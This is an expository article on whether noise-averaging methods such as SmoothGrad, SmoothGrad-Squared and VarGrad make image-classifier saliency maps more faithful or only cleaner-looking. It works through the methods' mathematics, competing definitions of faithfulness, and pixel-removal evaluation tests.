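# Does noise averaging make saliency maps more faithful or only cleaner-looking?

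## Saliency maps, noise averaging and what "faithful" can mean

A saliency map scores each input feature of a machine-learning model by its importance to the model's output. For an image classifier the features are pixels, so the map is a picture that is brighter where the scores are higher. People use these maps to find out why a network chose a label, for instance whether it based a diagnosis on medically relevant tissue in a scan or on something incidental. The simplest maps are computed directly from the network's derivatives and tend to look like television static with a faint outline of the object.

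Noise averaging methods aim to reduce the static. They add random noise to the input many times, compute a map for each noisy copy and combine the maps into one. The best-known method is SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues at Google introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017). Two later variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, combine the noisy maps using different formulas. The resulting maps usually look much cleaner, but researchers' tests of whether they also describe the network better do not always agree.

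### The class score and its gradient

An image classifier computes a number, the class score, for every class on its list, and outputs the class with the highest number. Write S_c(x) for the score of class c on image x. The raw gradient map is the array of partial derivatives

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x

with one entry for each pixel value. An entry of 2 means that brightening the pixel by a very small amount raises the class score by about twice that amount, and an entry of −2 means a fall at the same rate. In a linear model these derivatives are simply the weights, and they describe its behaviour everywhere. In a deep network they hold only in the immediate neighbourhood of one image.

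That restriction can make the map miss an important feature altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a very common activation function in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Going from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the output is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and the map assigns no importance to the network's only input.

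Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's actual and baseline values. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline, which gives x the full score of 1 in the example.

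Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes how the gradient is computed. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at ReLU units that were inactive on the image, and the guided version also blocks negative signals on the way back. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes this rule alongside related ones. The resulting maps are very sharp, but they no longer show the derivative of the class score.

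Noise averaging can wrap around any of these three methods. The one inside the wrapping is the base method.

### Where the speckle comes from

Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values while they moved an image slightly towards a noisy version of itself. A person could not tell the two images apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. A ReLU network behaves roughly like a surface of many flat facets, and its gradient jumps where one facet meets the next. Ordinary training does not limit how often this happens. On this account, the speckle depends mostly on which facet the image happens to fall on, so an average over nearby images should be more informative than the gradient at one point.

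A network's architecture can add its own pattern to the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) illustrates this with a 2 by 2 filter, with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, that moves two pixels at a time across a 16 by 16 image made entirely of ones. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels in every block of four and −1 at the fourth. This forms a regular grid even though the image is uniform. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in ResNet50, a standard image network. Fine-grained variation in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer, which shrinks an array by keeping only the largest value in each small window. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so some of the speckle does not come from what the network has learned.

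Some of the speckle depends on training. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a theory of why networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs have sparser gradient maps than ordinary ones. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in using a smoothed version of ReLU. On Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, this reduced their measure of fine-grained variation in the raw gradient map by nearly half. Speckle therefore depends on the particular network as well as on the method that draws the map, which makes it hard to dismiss as mere noise.

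### Three ways to combine the noisy copies

Let n be the number of noisy copies. The k-th copy is x + ε_k, where ε_k holds an independent random number for every pixel value, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Write g_k for the map that the base method yields on that copy. The three methods are, pixel by pixel:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σ g_k

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/n) Σ g_k²

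VarGrad = (1/n) Σ (g_k − SmoothGrad)²

The noise level σ sets the size of the neighbourhood around the image that SmoothGrad averages over. At σ = 0 every copy is the original image, so SmoothGrad is just the base method. As σ grows, the average includes images that look less like the original. Practitioners state σ as a share of the range of pixel values, so 10% noise on a scale from 0 to 255 means a standard deviation of about 25. The sample count n determines how close the computed average comes to the value that infinitely many copies would give. The random error shrinks with the square root of n, while the number of gradient computations grows in proportion to n. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses 25 steps along the line for Integrated Gradients and 15 noisy copies, so a single map with Integrated Gradients as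 the base method takes 375 gradient computations.

Hooker and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant that is absent from the 2017 paper but is the default in the open-source code for SmoothGrad. Anyone who ran that code with its default settings and labeled the results "SmoothGrad" may have been reporting the squared version.

A simple identity ties the three together. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, write VarGrad as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and moving one term across gives

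SmoothGrad-Squared = VarGrad + (SmoothGrad)²

Software that divides by n − 1 instead of n increases every VarGrad score by the same factor, so the identity no longer holds exactly, but the ranking doesn't change. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are nearly equal where the gradient changes sign so often that its mean is close to zero.

How far the methods can part company is easiest to see with two pixels and four noisy copies:

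| Pixel | Gradients on the four copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks B first, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank A first, using the same eight numbers. SmoothGrad measures the average direction of a pixel's effect, and SmoothGrad-Squared measures its average strength regardless of direction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes VarGrad as picking out features whose gradient is locally unstable.

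Because the noise falls on all the pixels at once, two quite different networks could give A a zero under SmoothGrad and a 9 under SmoothGrad-Squared. In one, the class score is a fine sawtooth in the brightness of A, and the ups and downs cancel over any change large enough to see. In the other, brightening A raises the score when its neighbours are dark and lowers it when they are light, so A matters a good deal even though its average effect is zero. The two results therefore don't show that either the zero or the 9 is a mistake.

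### Ranking by signed value and ranking by size

Many tests use only the order of the pixels, and a method with signed scores allows two orders. Suppose one pixel scores −5 and another scores 2. Ranking by signed value puts the pixel scoring 2 first, because it raises the class score. Ranking by absolute value puts the pixel scoring −5 first, because it affects the class score more strongly.

Smilkov and colleagues found that whether to keep the gradient's sign or take its absolute value depends on the images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is always white on black, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In ImageNet photographs, the absolute value gave clearer maps. They suggest that the sign there depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*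 (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows maps both ways and computes rank correlations with and without the sign.

The choice matters for any comparison with SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, whose scores are never negative. If either is compared with a signed gradient map, a difference in results could come from the averaging or from the loss of the sign. The name "SmoothGrad" is also used for both signed and unsigned averages. The original formula averages signed values, but Sarpong and Commey write it with the absolute value inside the average, which would give pixel A a score of 3 and pixel B a score of 1, reversing their order in the table. They add that only the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the class score.

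### What the 2017 experiments did

Smilkov and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and a small network for MNIST digits. They first varied the noise level on pictures of gazelles, using 50 noisy copies of each. They judged that 10% to 20% noise gave a good balance between a sharp map and one that kept the structure of the image, although the ideal level differed from image to image. Then they varied the number of copies at 10% noise and saw little change beyond 50. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies, partly because of the 2017 recommendations.

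They compared SmoothGrad with other methods by inspecting a random sample of 200 images by eye. One criterion was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object of interest and not on the background. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. The other criterion was discriminativity. For images with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other and checked whether the highlights for each class fell on the matching object. SmoothGrad again looked best. Averaging also made the maps of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation more coherent, and so did adding noise to the images during training.

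There was no quantitative test. The stated reason was that no ground truth exists to test a map against. Hooker and colleagues similarly point out that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Judging maps by eye was accepted practice at the time. But judging them by visual coherence assumes that the network uses the object and ignores the background, and whether it does is often what a user of the map wants to find out.

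The 2017 paper acknowledges that the speckled maps may be faithful, and that pixels scattered seemingly at random may be central to the network's decision. It argues that the fluctuating derivatives make the opposite view plausible, but says more evidence is needed.

### Is the speckle a true description?

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random values. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed. The raw gradient maps were still consistently non-zero on the patch across the test images. Kim and colleagues conclude that such maps can be untruthful, but not that all speckle marks irrelevant features.

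The experiment is good evidence that networks fail to filter out irrelevant input, but much weaker evidence against the gradient. A patch that is irrelevant to the task can still affect the network's output. If the derivative of the class score at a patch pixel is not zero, a small change to that pixel alters the score, so a map that marks the pixel shows a real sensitivity, even though that sensitivity is useless for the task.

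Two later groups interpreted the same fine-grained variation in opposite ways. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that it reflects a ReLU network's actual reliance on fine detail, so smoothing makes the map clearer but may make it less faithful. Muzellec and colleagues regard the variation as an artifact and recommend filtering it out. As evidence, they used the gradient to predict how the score changes when the image changes, and found that removing the fine-grained part made the predictions only slightly less accurate.

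Much of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. Mehrpanah and colleagues define unfaithfulness as the distance between a method's map and the raw gradient, which they measure through a proxy. By that definition the raw gradient is perfectly faithful, and any smoothing can only make the map less faithful. Muzellec and colleagues measure faithfulness by inserting and deleting pixels in order of their importance in the map and recording the class score. This changes the image a lot, and a derivative at one point may not be a good guide to the effect of such large changes. Both groups could be right about the quantity they measure. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still treats it as uncertain whether the speckle encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

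### Faithfulness, plausibility and visual clarity

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), an ideal map marks every image region that substantially influences the output and no other region. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what a person expects to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gave this distinction its usual form in work on language models, and its argument also applies to images. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. People's judgements measure plausibility instead. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend,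 along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

They also warn that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting does not show which words the model used.

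Visual clarity is a third property, how clean and coherent the map looks whether or not it is right. It is easy to confuse with plausibility because a compact bright blob on the object has both, although the same blob on an empty patch of sky would be clear without being plausible. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) measures these properties separately. It uses the effect of removing features for faithfulness, overlap with the object's outline for what it calls coherence, and another score for how focused the map is. It also measures continuity, the similarity between the map of an image and the map of a noisy copy. Noise averaging has an advantage on continuity because it already averages over such copies.

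Even with plausibility and clarity set aside, "faithful" can mean different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three established measures and prove that any two of them can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In a made-up example, a class score is 0.6 if region A or region B of an image is visible, plus 0.4 if region C is visible, so the full image scores 1. One map marks only A and another marks only C. Keeping only the marked region gives a score of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for C, so the first map looks better. Deleting the marked region leaves the score at 1 for A, because B is still visible, but lowers it to 0.6 for C, so the second map looks better. Both measurements are correct, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general demand for faithfulness doesn't settle which to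 use, so an evaluator has to justify the choice by the purpose of the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a counterexample can nearly always be found. It is therefore more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

### The kinds of test

Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests in 2017 because they could not think of one that distinguished a bad map from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the image. Later researchers used empirical tests anyway, and those tests run into this problem at different points.

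- Mathematical analysis works out what quantity the average approaches as the number of noisy copies grows, and how that quantity relates to the model.
- ROAR (Remove and Retrain) deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new model and counts a larger fall in accuracy as the sign of a better map, while KAR (Keep and Retrain) keeps only those pixels and counts higher accuracy as the sign.
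- Checks on the removal tests themselves examine whether the shape of the deleted region gives away the class, and whether smooth, block-like regions gain an advantage that has nothing to do with the model.
- Perturbation tests without retraining delete or insert pixels and record the response of the original model, and one of them, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels so that the altered image looks less unnatural.
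- Model-randomization tests replace the learned weights with random ones and check that the map changes.
- Localization scores measure how much of the map falls inside a marked object, which *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) calls a proxy because a classifier that uses the background will make even a faithful map score badly; some experimenters avoid the problem by planting a feature that they know the model uses.
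- Experiments with people measure which maps viewers prefer and whether the maps help them to predict the model's output or to find its faults.

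## What the averaged map describes, mathematically

Signed SmoothGrad, with the raw gradient as its base method, estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the model. The blurred model and the original can respond very differently to a tiny change in a pixel but almost identically to a large one, so how well SmoothGrad describes the original depends on what size of change matters to the map's user. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do not estimate the gradient of a blurred model.

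### The gradient of a blurred model

Write S(x) for the class score and ε for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The blurred model's score at x is the average of the original model's scores on noisy copies of x,

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

where E stands for the average over all possible noise. To find the slope of this new function at pixel i, raise that pixel by a small amount h. Let e_i be an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. The same noise can serve for both the raised image and the original, so

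[S_σ(x + h e_i) − S_σ(x)] / h = E[(S(x + ε + h e_i) − S(x + ε)) / h]

As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the derivative of the blurred model, and the fraction on the right becomes the derivative of the original model at a noisy copy. Hence

∂S_σ(x)/∂x_i = E[∂S(x + ε)/∂x_i]

and the right side is the value that SmoothGrad approaches as the number of copies grows.

The last step swaps the order of a limit and an average. Sarpong and Commey state the identity for models whose gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. The model must also have no jumps. A score that switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold has zero gradient on both sides, so SmoothGrad averages only zeros, even though the blurred score rises gradually through the threshold. ReLU networks have kinks but no jumps, and random noise lands exactly on a kink with probability zero, so the identity holds for these networks.

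In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) reach the same result by treating the average as a convolution, the operation behind the blur tool in a photo editor. They prove that the average over a finite number of copies is an unbiased estimate of the blurred gradient. Their argument also holds for non-Gaussian noise, and each noise distribution yields the gradient of a differently blurred model.

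The identity depends on keeping the gradients' signs until after the averaging, because opposite slopes cancel in the blurred model and absolute values cannot. Taking the absolute value afterwards is fine, since it gives the size of the blurred model's slope. Sarpong and Commey describe VarGrad, too, as an estimate of a smoothed model's gradient, but this does not follow. In a linear model, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so VarGrad is zero at every pixel, while the blurred model's gradient equals the model's weights.

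This result does not fully hold for other base methods. With Integrated Gradients, the attributions for each noisy copy add up to the difference between that copy's class score and the baseline's. The averaged attributions therefore add up to the difference between the image's blurred class score and the baseline's ordinary class score. Guided Backpropagation does not compute a derivative of the class score, so its average is not the gradient of a blurred model.

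### A line with a ripple

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) is a straight line with a fine ripple. The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, but it is so steep that the derivative, 1 + 5 cos(500x), oscillates between −4 and 6. Each cycle spans about 0.013 in x.

With noise of standard deviation 0.01, averaging multiplies the cosine term by exp(−12.5), or about four millionths. SmoothGrad is therefore 1 to four decimal places at every x. VarGrad is the variance of 5 cos(500x) over many periods, about 12.5. SmoothGrad-Squared is 13.5, and averaging absolute values gives about 3.2.

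The raw gradient at x = 0 is 6. Multiplying a gradient by the size of a change gives a prediction of how far the output will move:

| Change in x, from 0 | Actual change in f | Predicted by the raw gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0058 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 6 | 1 |

For a change of 0.001, the raw gradient is nearly right and SmoothGrad is far too low. For changes of 0.1 and above, SmoothGrad is nearly right and the raw gradient is about six times too high. Neither is reliable at 0.01, the size of the noise. SmoothGrad is correct on average over changes of that size, but the ripple can still dominate any one of them. The raw gradient's value of 6 and SmoothGrad's value of 1 both describe f faithfully, but for changes of different sizes.

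The square root of VarGrad's 12.5, about 3.5, is the typical distance between the slope at a nearby point and the average slope. The 12.5 does not predict the change in f for any step. It depends on how steep the ripple is, not how high. If the ripple were 0.0001 sin(50,000x), a hundred times lower and a hundred times finer, VarGrad would still be 12.5, although f would stay within 0.0001 of a straight line.

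If we add a second input y so that the output is f(x) + 2y, then y matters twice as much as x for any sizeable change. SmoothGrad ranks y first, with a score of 2 to x's 1. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared both rank x first. VarGrad scores x at 12.5 and y at 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared scores x at 13.5 and y at 4. The raw gradient, ranked by absolute value, puts x first at about 73% of points.

The example also shows that the average can converge slowly. The standard error of SmoothGrad at a pixel is √(VarGrad/n). With 50 copies, the number beyond which Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their pictures, the error here is 0.5 on a true value of 1, so a map can look stable while the scores of individual pixels are still quite uncertain. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 5,000 copies.

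### The best straight line through the noisy copies

SmoothGrad can also be described without gradients, as the weights of a fitted linear model. LIME, a popular method, explains one prediction by altering the input many times, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple model to them. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study a version called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. They prove that C-LIME's weights and signed SmoothGrad are equal in expectation.

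The proof has two halves. When the noise is independent across pixels, the least-squares weight of pixel i is the covariance between the output and that pixel's noise, divided by the noise variance:

weight of pixel i = E[ε_i S(x + ε)] / σ²

Stein's lemma, a standard result about the normal distribution, shows that this expression equals E[∂S(x + ε)/∂x_i], which is SmoothGrad. The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the normal density at t is −t/σ² times the density. In the ripple example, the best straight line through the outputs has slope 1 when the inputs are scattered around x with standard deviation 0.01.

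Agarwal and colleagues checked the result on small neural networks trained on a simulated dataset, financial records of Polish companies and online shopping sessions. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanation with about 100 noisy copies. These datasets had at most 15 features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ordinary least-squares fit would need more than 150,528 samples to have a unique solution. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. For images, the equivalence is therefore mainly useful for interpreting SmoothGrad.

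Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, compare slopes instead of outputs. They look for the linear model whose weights w lie closest to the model's gradients on the noisy copies, which means minimising

E[‖∇S(x + ε) − w‖²]

where ∇S is the whole gradient map. The minimum is at the mean gradient, so the answer is again SmoothGrad, and as σ shrinks to zero it becomes the raw gradient. The error left over at the minimum is the sum of the VarGrad scores over all pixels. VarGrad therefore measures how badly a single slope summarises a pixel's effect. That is useful information, but it is closer to a warning about the SmoothGrad score than to a second estimate of importance.

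Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If an explanation fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the same kind could achieve over all inputs. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

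How much the theorem matters depends on how error is measured. If error is the gap between outputs, one explanation works almost equally well in every neighbourhood, because the line y = x stays within 0.01 of the rippled function everywhere. But if error is the gap between slopes, any single slope is off by at least 5 somewhere. The proof also works by finding an input where the explanation fits badly and building a neighbourhood that contains it, which may not be a neighbourhood anyone cares about.

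But their experiments show the effect with ordinary neighbourhoods. They trained networks on life-expectancy and loan data, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. A smaller change in the output counted as better. When they added Gaussian noise to those features, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best. But when they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients, LIME and several similar methods did better.

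### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo and colleagues came to a surprising conclusion in 2018: SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They expanded the gradient at a noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original image and then averaged over the noise. Terms with an odd power of the noise average to zero, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. Write M_i for the raw gradient at pixel i. The series begins

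SmoothGrad_i = M_i + (σ²/2) Σ_j ∂²M_i/∂x_j² + …

and continues with derivatives of still higher order. They found no term in it that corresponds to smoothing, only the raw gradient and a series of higher-order derivatives.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is not. The sum of second derivatives in the first correction, known as the Laplacian, is negative where a function peaks above its surroundings and positive where it dips below them. Adding a small multiple of it lowers the peaks and fills the dips, which is also how heat spreads through a metal plate. If Δ stands for the Laplacian, the complete series is

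(1 + σ²Δ/2 + (σ²Δ/2)²/2! + …) M_i = exp(σ²Δ/2) M_i

and this is the standard expansion of a Gaussian blur. The higher-order derivatives are the smoothing, written in terms of what happens at a single point.

The ripple shows why this is hard to see term by term. Each application of σ²Δ/2 multiplies the cosine by −12.5, so at x = 0 the series is

1 + 5 × (1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − 325.5 + …)

The terms grow before they shrink, and they cancel almost completely, leaving 1.00002. Stopping after the first correction would give −56.5.

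*On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) shows, without using a series, that if a function never changes by more than L per unit of distance, the gradient of its blurred version never changes by more than L/σ per unit. Increasing the noise level σ therefore lowers the limit on how fast the map can change. Agarwal and colleagues give a similar bound with a constant half as large, which is too small. The function |x| has slopes of −1 and 1, so L is 1 and their bound would be 0.5/σ, but its blurred slope rises at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero.

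### What VarGrad measures

The same expansion explains VarGrad. To first order, the gradient at a noisy copy is

M_i(x + ε) ≈ M_i(x) + Σ_j H_ij ε_j

where H_ij is the second derivative of the class score with respect to pixels i and j. The first term is the same for every copy, so it adds nothing to the variance. The noise values are independent, each with variance σ², which leaves

VarGrad_i ≈ σ² Σ_j H_ij²

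For weak noise, VarGrad at pixel i is approximately the noise variance times the sum of the squared entries in row i of H, the matrix of second derivatives. The entry H_ii measures how the pixel's effect changes with its own brightness, and the other entries measure how its effect changes with the brightness of other pixels. VarGrad therefore scores how strongly a pixel interacts with the rest of the image when the noise is weak.

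Seo and colleagues describe VarGrad as independent of the gradient. More exactly, it depends only on how the gradient varies around the image, not on its value at the image. This can make the map seriously unfaithful. For example, suppose the class score is 10a + bc for three pixels a, b and c. Pixel a has a large, steady effect, but VarGrad gives it a score of zero. It gives b and c a score of σ² each, even when both are so dark that a small change in either hardly affects the output. SmoothGrad-Squared keeps the steady effect because it adds the square of the mean gradient to the variance.

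The leading term is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. For the ripple with σ = 0.01, the leading term ranges from 0 to 625 depending on x, while the true value is about 12.5 everywhere. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivatives of an image network fluctuate under changes too small to see, and their recommended noise of 10% to 20% is plainly visible, so the leading term is probably a poor approximation to VarGrad maps as people actually make them. The published series also omits some products of different derivatives, such as the first and third derivatives of the gradient. These products first appear at order σ⁴, so omitting them doesn't affect the leading term.

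ReLU networks raise a more basic difficulty, because all second and higher derivatives of the class score are zero within each flat facet. A Taylor series around an image inside a facet therefore implies that SmoothGrad equals the raw gradient and VarGrad equals zero at any noise level, which is false once the noise moves some copies into other facets. Seo and colleagues assume that the network ends in a function such as softmax, which converts scores to probabilities. This adds some curvature within each facet but does not remove the kinks between facets.

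One defense of using the series relies on theoretical results that a neural network can closely approximate any smooth function. But two functions with similar outputs don't necessarily have similar slopes. For example, a function with small, rapid ripples can stay within 0.01 of a straight line and still have very different derivatives.

For a ReLU network, what counts is how often the noise crosses from one facet to another and how much the gradient differs between them. With two facets whose gradients at a pixel are a and b, and a share p of the copies landing in the second,

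SmoothGrad = (1 − p)a + pb

VarGrad = p(1 − p)(a − b)²

The one-input network from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has zero gradient at x = 2 because its output is flat beyond x = 1. With σ = 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1. SmoothGrad is then 0.16 and VarGrad 0.13, so both assign some importance to an input whose raw gradient is zero. With σ = 0.1, the kink at x = 1 is ten standard deviations away, and both are practically zero. Noise averaging can reveal the importance of a feature in a flat region only if the noise reaches the edge of that region.

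### Stability and distance from the raw map

More noise should also make maps less dependent on the accidents of training. Ye and Farnia measure stability by how much a map changes when a single training example changes. They derive an upper limit on this change for the raw gradient and another for SmoothGrad. The second equals the first multiplied by

(K/σ)^(1/(1 + βc))

Here K depends on the size of the network's weights, β limits how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change, and c sets the size of the training steps. As σ grows, the factor falls towards zero.

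The theorem compares two upper bounds, which does not prove that one map is more stable than the other. The factor is below 1 only when σ exceeds K. As σ approaches zero, SmoothGrad turns into the raw gradient, but its bound becomes infinite. If βc is large, the exponent is close to zero, so extra noise lowers the bound very slowly. The theorem also requires a smooth training loss, step sizes that shrink during training, and rescaling of noisy inputs that would otherwise be too large.

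The second half of the trade-off concerns what they call fidelity, the distance between the smoothed map and the raw one. They bound it by

Λσ√m

where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the network's weights. This is also an upper limit, and the actual distance need not keep growing with σ. In the ripple example it levels off once the cosine has averaged out, and in a linear model it is always zero. The proof needs an activation function whose slope changes gradually, so it does not cover plain ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

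The experiments are more persuasive than the bounds. Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. As the noise increased, the two maps moved closer together and each moved further from its own raw gradient map. For ResNet50 networks trained on 500,000 ImageNet images each, they also compared each map's 500 highest-scoring pixels. With 15% noise, the overlap, measured as shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set, rose from 0.061 to 0.122, which is an increase from about 58 shared pixels to about 109. The overlap also increased in every comparison between networks of different designs.

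The pixel overlap is better evidence of stability than the distance between maps. When positive and negative gradients cancel, the averaged map has smaller values throughout, and two maps with smaller values are closer together even if their patterns are no more alike. Shrinking alone does not affect the overlap, because it does not change which pixels rank highest.

Stability is still separate from faithfulness. A method that ignored the network and always marked the edges in the photograph would be perfectly stable. Two networks trained on different images may also rely on different pixels, in which case a faithful method should give different maps. Ye and Farnia recognise in their advice that someone looking for the cause of a misclassification needs a map that reflects the particular network, while someone using networks to learn about the data wants results that don't depend on one training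 run.

Distance from the raw map is harder to accept as a loss of faithfulness. Ye and Farnia call it natural to treat the unsmoothed map as the ground truth, and Mehrpanah and colleagues built the same assumption into their own measure. The assumption is correct by definition for infinitesimal changes to the image, but it can be badly wrong for larger ones. In the ripple example, going from the raw gradient of 6 to SmoothGrad's 1 counts as an error of 5, even though SmoothGrad's value is a much better guide to the effect of any change of 0.1 or more.

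Smoothing can still lose information about the classification, because the blurred model is not the model that classified the image. With 150,528 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and 15% noise, nearly every noisy copy lies about 58 units from the original, where changing one value from its minimum to its maximum is a distance of 1. SmoothGrad therefore averages the network's behaviour over very noisy images, which the network may treat differently from clean photographs. A large distance between the smoothed and raw maps could mean that averaging removed an irrelevant ripple or that the smoothed map describes how the network handles noise, and the distance alone can't distinguish the two.

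### Noise that leaves the range of valid images

Some of the noisy copies are not valid images, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and can push pixel values outside the valid range. At 20% noise, a pixel halfway between the limits leaves the range in about 1% of copies, and a black pixel does so in half of them. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted the out-of-range values in 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Every photograph had some, and they made up 12.62% of all pixel values.

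In their view, this is why some speckle remains in SmoothGrad maps however many copies are averaged. Extra copies reduce random error but not the share of out-of-range values. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise in proportion to the distance between its value and the nearer limit of the range. At their recommended setting, the standard deviation is that distance divided by about 2.24, so a mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22% of the range, and pixels near black or white get much less.

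The count shows that out-of-range values are common, but not how much they alter the map. Zhou and colleagues assume that the two are linked when they define residual noise as the probability of leaving the range. The network still has a well-defined gradient at an impossible pixel value, and the blurred-model identity holds whether or not the noisy copies are valid images. The objection is about relevance, since no real photograph could produce those inputs.

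AdaptGrad also changes what the map describes. A pixel at either end of the valid range gets no noise, so for an image of only pure black and pure white, AdaptGrad would return the raw gradient map. For any other image, the map is the gradient of a model blurred with noise fitted to that image, so maps of two different images describe differently blurred models. Keeping pixel values within range does not make the noisy copies look like photographs. A picture with 20% static is just as unlike the clean images a network was trained on, whether or not all its pixel values are valid.

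## Removing pixels and retraining the model

Removal tests delete the highest-ranked pixels in a saliency map and measure how far classification accuracy falls. They are an experimental way to investigate whether those pixels carry the information a network needs to recognise the image, which the mathematics of the averaging formulas does not show.

### Why deletion alone is ambiguous

Deleting a pixel means replacing it with something else, usually a fixed colour. The network's accuracy may then fall because the deleted pixels mattered, or because an image with scattered grey dots is so unlike the ordinary photographs it was trained on.

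In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, an earlier version of their benchmark paper, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs then classified 0.5% of the altered images correctly. A new ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% for a network trained and tested on intact images.

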